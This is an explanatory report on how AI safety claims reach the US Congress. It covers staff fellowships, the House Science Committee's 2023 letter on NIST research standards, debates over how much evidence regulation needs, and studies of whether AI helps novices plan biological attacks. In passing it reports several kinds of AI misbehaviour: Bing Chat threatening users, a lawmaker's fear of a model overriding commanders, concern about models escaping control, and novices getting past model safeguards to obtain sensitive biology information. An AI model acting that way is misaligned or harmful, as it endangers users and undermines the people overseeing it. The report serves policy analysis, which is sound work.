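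Wagstaff joined the office of Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, where she analysed AI bills, trained colleagues to use AI, and met constituents, companies and agencies. She also helped write a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) argues for the bill using the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers explained that they had not believed technology could do this. The harm had already happened, anybody could understand it, and the proposed remedy followed from it directly.

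The bill needed a Republican co-leader, preferably one on the Senate Commerce Committee. Wagstaff's slides show the kinds of answers that offices gave. One pointed out that Kelly was not on the committee, another was focused on a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Others declined or said they might cosponsor but not lead. No office in her list disputed that consumers misunderstand AI. Their objections concerned committees, priorities and money, which is close to what Wasil's critic would have predicted.

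Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, agreed to co-lead the bill, and the two senators introduced it on 30 July 2024 after months of work. Rounds's office had also received one of the six fellows, which may have made the conversation easier. The bill did not pass. In May 2025, four senators introduced a new version that merged it with a similar bill. This version dropped the national strategy and provided no funds, which largely satisfied the office that had wanted the bill to cost nothing. In July 2025, it was awaiting action by the Commerce Committee.

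### What committee staff need to know

Booth advised the Democrats on the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Her examples are narrower than Wasil's or CAIP's, and they start from existing law. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she calls it a common misconception that AI is not regulated in any meaningful way. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan or offered a worse rate. The Act does not mention AI, but she argues that it effectively rules out decision systems based on deep learning, because their reasoning is hard to explain.

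Banks and other lenders increasingly rent AI models and computing from technology companies. Booth then points out that five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate these suppliers, but two can't, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages. She recommends that Congress give that agency the same power. A committee aide can check all of this in an afternoon, and the argument doesn't depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become. But it is very hard to make this kind of argument about a danger that no agency has yet been set up to handle.

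While still working in the Senate, Booth told her future university in an interview that advocacy means finding people with the power to make changes and "bringing them concrete proposals" (Brown CS, 2024). Wagstaff advises scientists to write a one-page policy brief and, ideally, deliver it in person. She also suggests telling Congress which AI issues it is overlooking and which are overhyped. An expert who tells an office that one fear is exaggerated gives the staff a reason to believe the expert's next warning.

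Outsiders can also be useful for what they remember about earlier legislation. Stanford FSI's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* describes a legislative fellow who was working on the renewal of a 2015 cybersecurity law and called a professor who had helped draft it.

Booth and Wagstaff say much less about what wasted their time. Both now encourage scientists to get involved, so they have little reason to complain about visitors. But some mistakes can be inferred from what they do say. If a visitor told Banking Committee staff that AI is unregulated, Booth would recognise the mistake at once. Wagstaff writes that the country has "almost no federal AI regulation", which is compatible with Booth's view because she is counting laws written for AI and Booth is counting laws that apply to it. Green-Lowe makes the most careful claim of the three, that no federal law requires AI developers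 to guard against existential risks, and an aide who knew every statute Booth cites could still accept it.

### What may have changed since 2023

All these accounts from 2023 to 2025 include requests for short documents and ready-made text, and worries about cost and allies. These probably reflect how congressional offices work in any year. The welcome Wasil received is more likely to have depended on the timing. He said so at the time, noting that Congress had not yet settled its opinions on AI and that nobody knew how long that would last.

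Around the start of 2025, Wasil added a review of his own account. He wrote that offices now accepted that AI mattered for national security, so advocates gained little by repeating it and should explain particular dangers, above all AI systems with the wrong goals. He also identified a new obstacle in Washington's habit of responding to a dangerous new technology by making sure the United States develops it first. Advocates who think the technology could escape control therefore have to show why winning the race would not solve the problem. In 2023 Wasil was mostly telling staff things they did not know, which is easier than changing an opinion they already hold.

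Industry helped form those opinions. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI overwhelmingly represented technology companies. In the autumn of 2023 the Senate also held nine closed forums for senators and staff, each with more than 20 experts. Wagstaff lists one on "risks and doomsday scenarios", along with others on innovation, the workforce and elections.

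Staff can now get basic explanations of AI from many sources. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute for AI, lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as a dinner speaker at its August 2026 congressional training course. The R Street Institute said its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, a 2025 evening course for House and Senate staff, would cover the benefits of competition and the pitfalls of the government picking winners. Staffers who would once have asked Wasil what a language model was may now already know, and may also have absorbed their teachers' views on regulation.

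Members' questions have also become more specific. An article on the website of Rep. Min's office describes a private discussion of AI in April 2026 at which one House member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. His fear was also about AI overriding the people in charge of it, but it was very different from the version safety advocates had been bringing to Congress.

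The number of AI bills has also grown, from 155 on Congress's website in July 2025 to 351 by the following February, according to Wagstaff's slides. Few become law, and those that do treat present and future harms differently. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a harm that already had victims. It requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request. For more speculative harms, her entry for the 2026 defence bill includes a steering committee on the future of AI.

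In an August 2026 Fortune article, *Congress needs an AI framework now*, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for safety legislation, wrote that lawmakers were no longer debating AI governance in the abstract. The manager had spent a year working with members and staff on named bills and disclosed a direct stake in their passage. Not everyone on Capitol Hill has reached that stage. Keeping Pace, a 2026 newsletter for congressional staff, suggests a practice question for a chatbot in which an aide to a member from Iowa has just met a healthcare company and needs to know what "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) stands for.

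## The House Science Committee's letter on AI safety research

Visitors like Wasil had to guess what evidence congressional staff would accept. In December 2023, leaders of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology set out a standard in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement methods and technical standards. Three Democrats and three Republicans signed the letter, which was addressed to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They described the problems they saw in AI safety research and asked NIST to hold the researchers it funded to the standards of other federal science.

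*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories of the 14 December letter: the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders from both parties of two subcommittees. One of the subcommittee leaders was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has since led much of the House's work on AI. The letter names committee staff as contacts, and staff probably drafted most of it.

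### Why the committee wrote

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, which would write technical guidance and pay outside researchers. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, told Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that NIST officials met with committee staff on 2 November and said the agency planned to give grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice. She added that officials did not mention the grants at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The letter went out on 14 December.

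Two unnamed people told Politico that one of the groups was RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government. They said the committee was uneasy because RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that also funds work on catastrophic AI risk. One of the two worked for a major technology company, which had its own interest in how NIST defined safety. The committee would not confirm that it meant RAND, whose chief executive had testified to it that June (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

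The members were therefore complaining about procedure as well as science. People don't need to understand AI to object to noncompetitive grants, which may be partly why members of both parties signed so readily. NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision.

### Five failings

The members wrote that organisations in the field routinely "fail to provide evidence of their claims" and "hide behind secrecy". They also objected to results that nobody can reproduce, evaluations that don't measure what they are supposed to, and reliance on work that has not had robust review. They gave examples in footnotes.

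One example was the extinction statement, which has signatures but no data. The members were right about that, but its drafters wrote it as a public declaration, so it is poor evidence of how AI safety researchers do research.

Reproducing a result means following the same method and getting the same answer. This is often impossible with commercial AI, because companies keep training data private and replace or withdraw models. The footnotes also cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 preprint in which Microsoft researchers argued that an early version of GPT-4 showed the beginnings of general intelligence. Outsiders couldn't use that version, so they couldn't repeat the preprint's tests. The example shows that the members objected to inflated claims about what AI can do as well as to warnings.

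Secrecy is sometimes justified. A researcher who finds that a model gives useful advice on making a weapon should not publish the advice. Reviewers with access to the confidential material could still check the study, but a staffer with only the public version would have to trust the reviewers.

An evaluation has construct validity if it measures what its name refers to. A chatbot that passes a medical exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, but not that it is safe for patients. The members cited a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues on the limits of AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, rely on the same paper, although they want governments to act sooner. They also cite a later study, which found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflect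 how capable it is. A company could therefore report progress on safety after only building a more capable model. Construct validity is the most useful item on the committee's list because staff can apply it equally easily to companies' reassurances and campaigners' warnings.

The committee cited a RAND report on whether AI could help people plan biological attacks as its example of work without robust review. RAND's final study, published after the letter, found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

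### The letter tested by its own criteria

In Politico's updated story, RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick said that the committee had misrepresented the report, which she said had gone through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of review. By Politico's account, the committee's complaint was about academic peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a paper to experts and can reject it, whereas RAND runs its own review. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, ask for rigour, transparency about methods and funding, and independence, and come with guidance for reviewers of its reports.

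RAND did have the report reviewed, but the committee is right that RAND controlled the review. The committee's wording still allows RAND's process, because it gave academic peer review as an example of robust review, not as the only acceptable kind. Staff who accepted only academic peer review would also have to discard most of what the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office give them.

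The members' treatment of the *Sparks* paper is harder to defend. They called its claim "debunked," citing a preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). That paper had passed review by the time of the letter, so citing the early version only looks like a breach of their own rule. AIhub (2023) listed it among the outstanding papers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two days before the letter. According to the NeurIPS (2023) schedule, it was presented on the day the members wrote.

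The paper, however, addresses a different claim. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these sudden jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model gets a point only if all five digits of a sum are right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent as models grow, its chance of a fully correct answer jumps from 3 to 17 to 59 percent.

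Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models and on published results from a large set of benchmarks. They did not test whether GPT-4 showed signs of general intelligence, so they could not have refuted that claim. They concluded only that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". A staffer who reports this as "debunked" is overstating the finding, which is the kind of error the committee complains about in its letter.

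Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two exam-style benchmarks still turned sharply upward at a certain point under smooth measures. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), disputes the mirage explanation for tasks such as modular arithmetic, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The members could have read the abstract in 2023, but not these later papers.

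The members also wrote that findings in the field are "often self-referential". A few footnotes can show that bad examples exist, but not how common they are. The members' criteria are still sound, and a reader can accept them without agreeing with their judgment of the whole field.

### Reception

Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter as noting that AI safety methods "are contested and lack scientific validity". The institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was urging NIST to develop methods that protect people's rights. Its summary is stronger than the passages the members quoted in their press release, which mention disagreement over scope and definitions, and findings that had not benefited from expert criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher and co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence,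 told Politico that Congress was beginning to see how much measurement matters.

RAND's funding became a partisan subject the following year. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND asking it to explain its role in drafting Biden's executive order and to list its federal grants on AI and misinformation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He linked RAND to Open Philanthropy, the AI company Anthropic and what he called the administration's censorship of social media. Cruz did not identify an error in RAND's research on AI. His questions about its funding were legitimate, but the answers would not show whether the findings were correct.

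### What became of the institute

After criticising the science, the committee later supported the institute. In 2024, with Lucas still in the chair, it approved a bill to create a national centre for evaluating the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press. In May 2025 the leaders of the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role because the United States needed to understand China's progress in AI. The institute continued under the new administration with a new mission statement and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk.

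In June 2026 the Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

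The centre's whole budget for 2026 was therefore smaller than what Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023. Congress can object to privately funded safety research, but its staff will keep receiving it unless Congress pays for more public research. Lofgren may soon have more influence over this, as she is poised to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterm elections. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), she named AI as one of three priorities, though she expected it to be harder to agree on than fusion or quantum technology.

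### How much evidence to require before acting

The 2023 letter was about which researchers deserve public money. In 2024 Lofgren applied a similar standard to California's SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. She and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, arguing in part that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The legislature then passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

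Casper and colleagues, who are computer scientists, cite both statements as examples of a standard they think is too high.

1. The existing evidence about AI is a biased sample of its risks, because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record.
2. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some risks, however serious they are.
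3. Industries facing regulation have repeatedly called for more evidence in order to delay it.
4. Some rules oblige companies to produce evidence and cost them little, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules.

They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to find out more about the risks.

Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Their example of an unprecedented harm is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those flights were real evidence, and they helped engineers discount warnings.

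However, the bias in the evidence isn't all in one direction, because companies may hide dangers while non-profits that raise money to prevent catastrophe have reasons to emphasise them. Casper and colleagues show that the evidence is incomplete, which is a good reason to look for more, but they don't show that the missing evidence would be alarming.

A high standard of evidence might also favour industry if companies can produce more of it than anyone else. Tran and colleagues call this danger "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of decisions by submitting large volumes of complex material. In their data, however, businesses cited far fewer research articles than universities or civil society groups did. On AI, companies' advantage comes more from what they know about their own models and don't publish.

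Casper and colleagues describe how industries delayed action by spreading doubt about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. This history is the most quoted part of their argument and the easiest to misuse. They print an extract from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and others beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The extracts are strikingly similar, but people also ask for evidence when it is missing. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who demanded proof were ignoring proof that existed. In 2024 there was no comparable proof of AI causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about people from quotations out of context.

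The ozone layer is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays that used the suspect chemicals in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the ozone hole. But the prediction rested on chemistry that laboratories could test, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes. A warning about loss of control has weaker support, and the remedies some advocates propose, such as a halt to development, would cost far more.

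Casper and colleagues answer the question of cost well by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they propose 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

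Rules that require companies to record their risks also counter a perverse incentive. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury.

The best objection to these rules is that they would burden companies more than Casper and colleagues allow. They call the burden of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it, and 15 requirements together would be harder for a new company to meet than for Google. They respond that the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things. They also reject the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter laws, because lawmakers would then be acting on evidence, which is what opponents of the rules ask for.

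Others object to acting on forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants new rules to wait until researchers understand the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. An office with no minimum standard can't choose between competing predictions of catastrophe, and will probably act on the one with the best-known advocate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports acting without probability estimates, applying the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's principle that governments should guard against the worst outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities to them. But that principle doesn't help decide which imagined catastrophes deserve attention.

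The camps disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani, Arora and 18 colleagues write in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it. They treat disagreement among experts as a reason for governments to speed up research. An earlier version from 2024 asked for a high evidentiary standard only where policy is "highly committal", which is nearly the distinction Casper and colleagues draw. Casper and colleagues found that version's recommendations vague, and criticised it because five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to industry.

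The *Science* article's co-authors also included people from both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang helped write the 2022 paper that defined them, and Sanmi Koyejo helped write the challenge to it. Despite that dispute, they agreed on what governments should do when scientists disagree. Stanford HAI's summary of the article suggests that policymakers help experts form a scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain. That would address the committee's complaint about conflicting definitions better than a stricter test for each grant.

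*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, also takes a middle position. It counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm. A forecast can meet this standard if someone can inspect how the forecaster made it. A published test of a model could also meet it, but the extinction statement would not.

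A reasonable rule for staff is to ask for more evidence when an action is more burdensome and harder to reverse. A question at a hearing or a research grant needs little, a reporting requirement needs somewhat more, and a ban needs a great deal. By this rule, the 2023 letter was too strict if it discouraged grants for weak fields, because research is how those fields improve, but it was right to ask that the research be good. The rule gives a mixed answer on SB 1047, which combined written safety plans with limits on releasing dangerous models.

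Some of the evidence that Lofgren found lacking in 2024 has since appeared, though not evidence of mass casualties. In August 2026 Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat on the Science Committee, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to a pending bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The next month a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to such "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (quoted in FedScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

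## Claims that AI makes biological weapons easier to build

In 2023 several witnesses told Congress that AI might soon help people build biological weapons. Most of the experiments that could test this warning came later, so, unlike most forecasts about AI, it can be checked against their results. Some of the evidence was disputed from the start, including an early RAND report that the House Science Committee cited as lacking robust review.

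### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with the same person using other available means, such as a search engine. Suppose 30 out of 100 people with a chatbot complete a difficult task. If 28 out of 100 similar people complete it with only a search engine, the uplift is two percentage points, and if only five do, it is 25. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group, and researchers need to assign people to the two groups at random, or the chatbot users may simply be more skilled.

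*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earliest studies, a 2023 exercise by Soice and others in which three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". But no group worked with the internet alone, so the students might have learned just as much from a search engine.

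### What Congress heard in 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by when they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present or about to be. In two to three years, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Loss of control was further off, and Amodei thought its "abstract and distant nature" made it hard for policymakers to address. He asked the senators to concentrate on the two-to-three-year risks, so he chose his main claim partly because a legislature could act on it.

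Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. The study covered steps in causing biological harm that require specialised knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. AI systems could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this to a substantial risk that systems would supply all of it in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

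Senators could not check the study because Amodei described it only in outline and offered a private briefing to anyone who wanted more. He had a good reason not to publish the details. He also had a commercial interest in warning about open-source models, which some of Anthropic's competitors release and Anthropic does not. But he was asking for compulsory tests that would apply to his own company.

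The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported a fear that AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years". It omitted Amodei's condition about guardrails and the upper end of his two-to-three-year range. A staffer who prepared a memo from the news report would have given the member a bolder forecast than Amodei's.

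Rocco Casagrande gave senators more detail that December, at the Senate's closed forum on AI risks and doomsday scenarios. He led Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that Anthropic had hired to test its models. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, said his team had asked the models each of several dozen questions at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Earlier versions had done significantly worse, so he expected the next generation to make fewer mistakes.

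Casagrande then told the senators that his tests had not shown whether the knowledge was enough to help an attacker, or whether an attacker could get it just as easily from a search engine or a library. He added that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to find out. His statement was more useful to staff than Amodei's because they learned from it which study to ask for.

### The critics' two tests

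In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn set two minimum tests for the claim. The substitution test is whether AI provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere. A chatbot that explains how to make gunpowder adds little, because encyclopedias already explain it. The blocker test is whether a lack of information is what stops people from building biological weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks.

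Some biosecurity specialists thought the claim failed the blocker test. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She told Semafor that building biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain in a laboratory and can't easily put into words (Matsakis, 2023, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*). Matsakis found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned this argument.

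The history of terrorism supports the specialists. In their final report on the subject, RAND's researchers counted only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median number of deaths was zero. They gave the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.02 percent, an error that staff could easily catch. Almost all of the record predates modern chatbots, however, so it shows only how hard the task has been so far.

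The blogger also complained that repetition had taken the place of evidence. The blogger followed every citation on biological risk in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which argued that some very capable models are too dangerous to release openly. One citation led to an Anthropic blog post and another to a newspaper report of Amodei's testimony, so both rested on the same unpublished study. Most of the remaining support came from the students' exercise, which had no comparison group. The blogger called this "an illusion of evidence". The blogger opposed restrictions on open models and wrote in a hostile tone, but anyone can repeat the check. A staffer who finds five sources for a claim about AI can follow their citations in the same way to learn how many studies they rely on.

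### The first controlled comparisons

RAND published a preliminary report in October 2023. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, states that AI could generate concerning text but leaves the practical effect to future research. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), followed in January. For the study, RAND asked teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan. Each of four scenarios had one team with only the internet and two teams that also had an AI model. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

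Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52. A gap this large would often appear by chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. One of the models refused many questions, so the result partly reflects its developer's safeguards.

Mouton and colleagues also tested three teams with different skills. A team of experienced chatbot users got the highest score of all 15, though fewer experts had scored its plan. The researchers attributed its success on the biology to careful reading of published papers, and concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI. The study had just four internet-only teams, and their scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

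About seven weeks before the final report, Casagrande had told senators that teams with AI in the same study planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, although the science was no better. The final report's main finding was that AI made no significant difference to the plans as a whole. Teams with one model had equal or higher operational scores in all four scenarios, but teams with the other did worse in two. Casagrande had called his result preliminary, but an office that filed his statement and never saw the report would still have the wrong impression.

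OpenAI published a larger test in early 2024. Half of its 100 participants had doctorates in biology and half were undergraduates. Peppin and colleagues report that participants with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, also concluded that language models did not "at this time" significantly increase the risk.

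At least one person who had shared the earlier warnings in a newsletter also publicised the new result, explaining in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* that having shared the warnings made this seem important. But "no significant difference" is easy to misread as "no difference". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the RAND and OpenAI experiments were too limited to be treated as conclusive and were best used to shape further research.

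Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and concluded that it did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They also noted that every study in their table except the students' exercise had involved Gryphon Scientific, so the field depended heavily on one firm. Some of the reviewers worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, which would benefit from lighter rules. Others were independent academics, including Stephen Casper, who wants rules requiring companies to produce the kind of evidence the review found lacking.

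### Higher test scores and stronger safeguards

AI models had improved by the time the review appeared. In April 2025 researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. The result undermined the argument that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find.

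RAND also published a much stronger warning in 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The 2024 report was an experiment with a comparison group, while the 2025 paper was an expert argument about newer models. Writing "RAND found" in a memo is therefore not enough, because a staffer can cite RAND for either side.

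Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, and OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had established that its model could give a novice serious help, but they could no longer rule it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's decision was based partly on its own trials, in which people with AI did notably better at planning how to obtain a weapon. Earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants.

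For a legislative office, the companies' decisions to add safeguards are evidence of what the companies believed. The decisions are more persuasive than testimony alone because the companies accepted extra cost and refused some customers' questions. They are weaker evidence of the danger itself, because a cautious company would add safeguards whether the risk was moderate or tiny.

### Novices with and without AI

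In early 2026 researchers published the comparison that Casagrande had asked for, and a second study that seemed to contradict it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the harder job of rebuilding a dangerous virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

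| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Participants with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the argument that laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

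After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it counts for less than the main result.

The trial was also too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of two funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

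Zhang and colleagues tested novices at a computer instead. They gave 57 people biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Participants with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that people were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

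The two results are compatible. The computer study is good evidence that AI passes the substitution test, because people with the internet and plenty of time could not find the same answers. The laboratory trial bears on the blocker test, and its result suggests that better answers were not enough to get most beginners through the practical work. A staffer told only that AI makes novices "four times better at biology" should ask whether the novices were answering questions on a computer or doing laboratory work.

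### Five times, or 1.2 percentage points

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* tries to estimate how much AI adds to the chance of a disaster, using a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

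An increase in yearly risk from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but "AI could make a deadly epidemic five times as likely" sounds alarming, while "AI could add about one percentage point to the yearly risk" sounds minor. Over ten years, the lower yearly risk adds up to about 3 percent and the higher one to about 14 percent. An extra 1.2 percent chance each year of at least 100,000 deaths is equivalent to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A staffer can avoid misleading anyone by giving the member both yearly figures to compare.

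Other forecasts also depend heavily on which event they cover and what condition they assume. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

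| Forecast | Yearly risk without the condition | Yearly risk with it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches the best virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times | 1.2 points |
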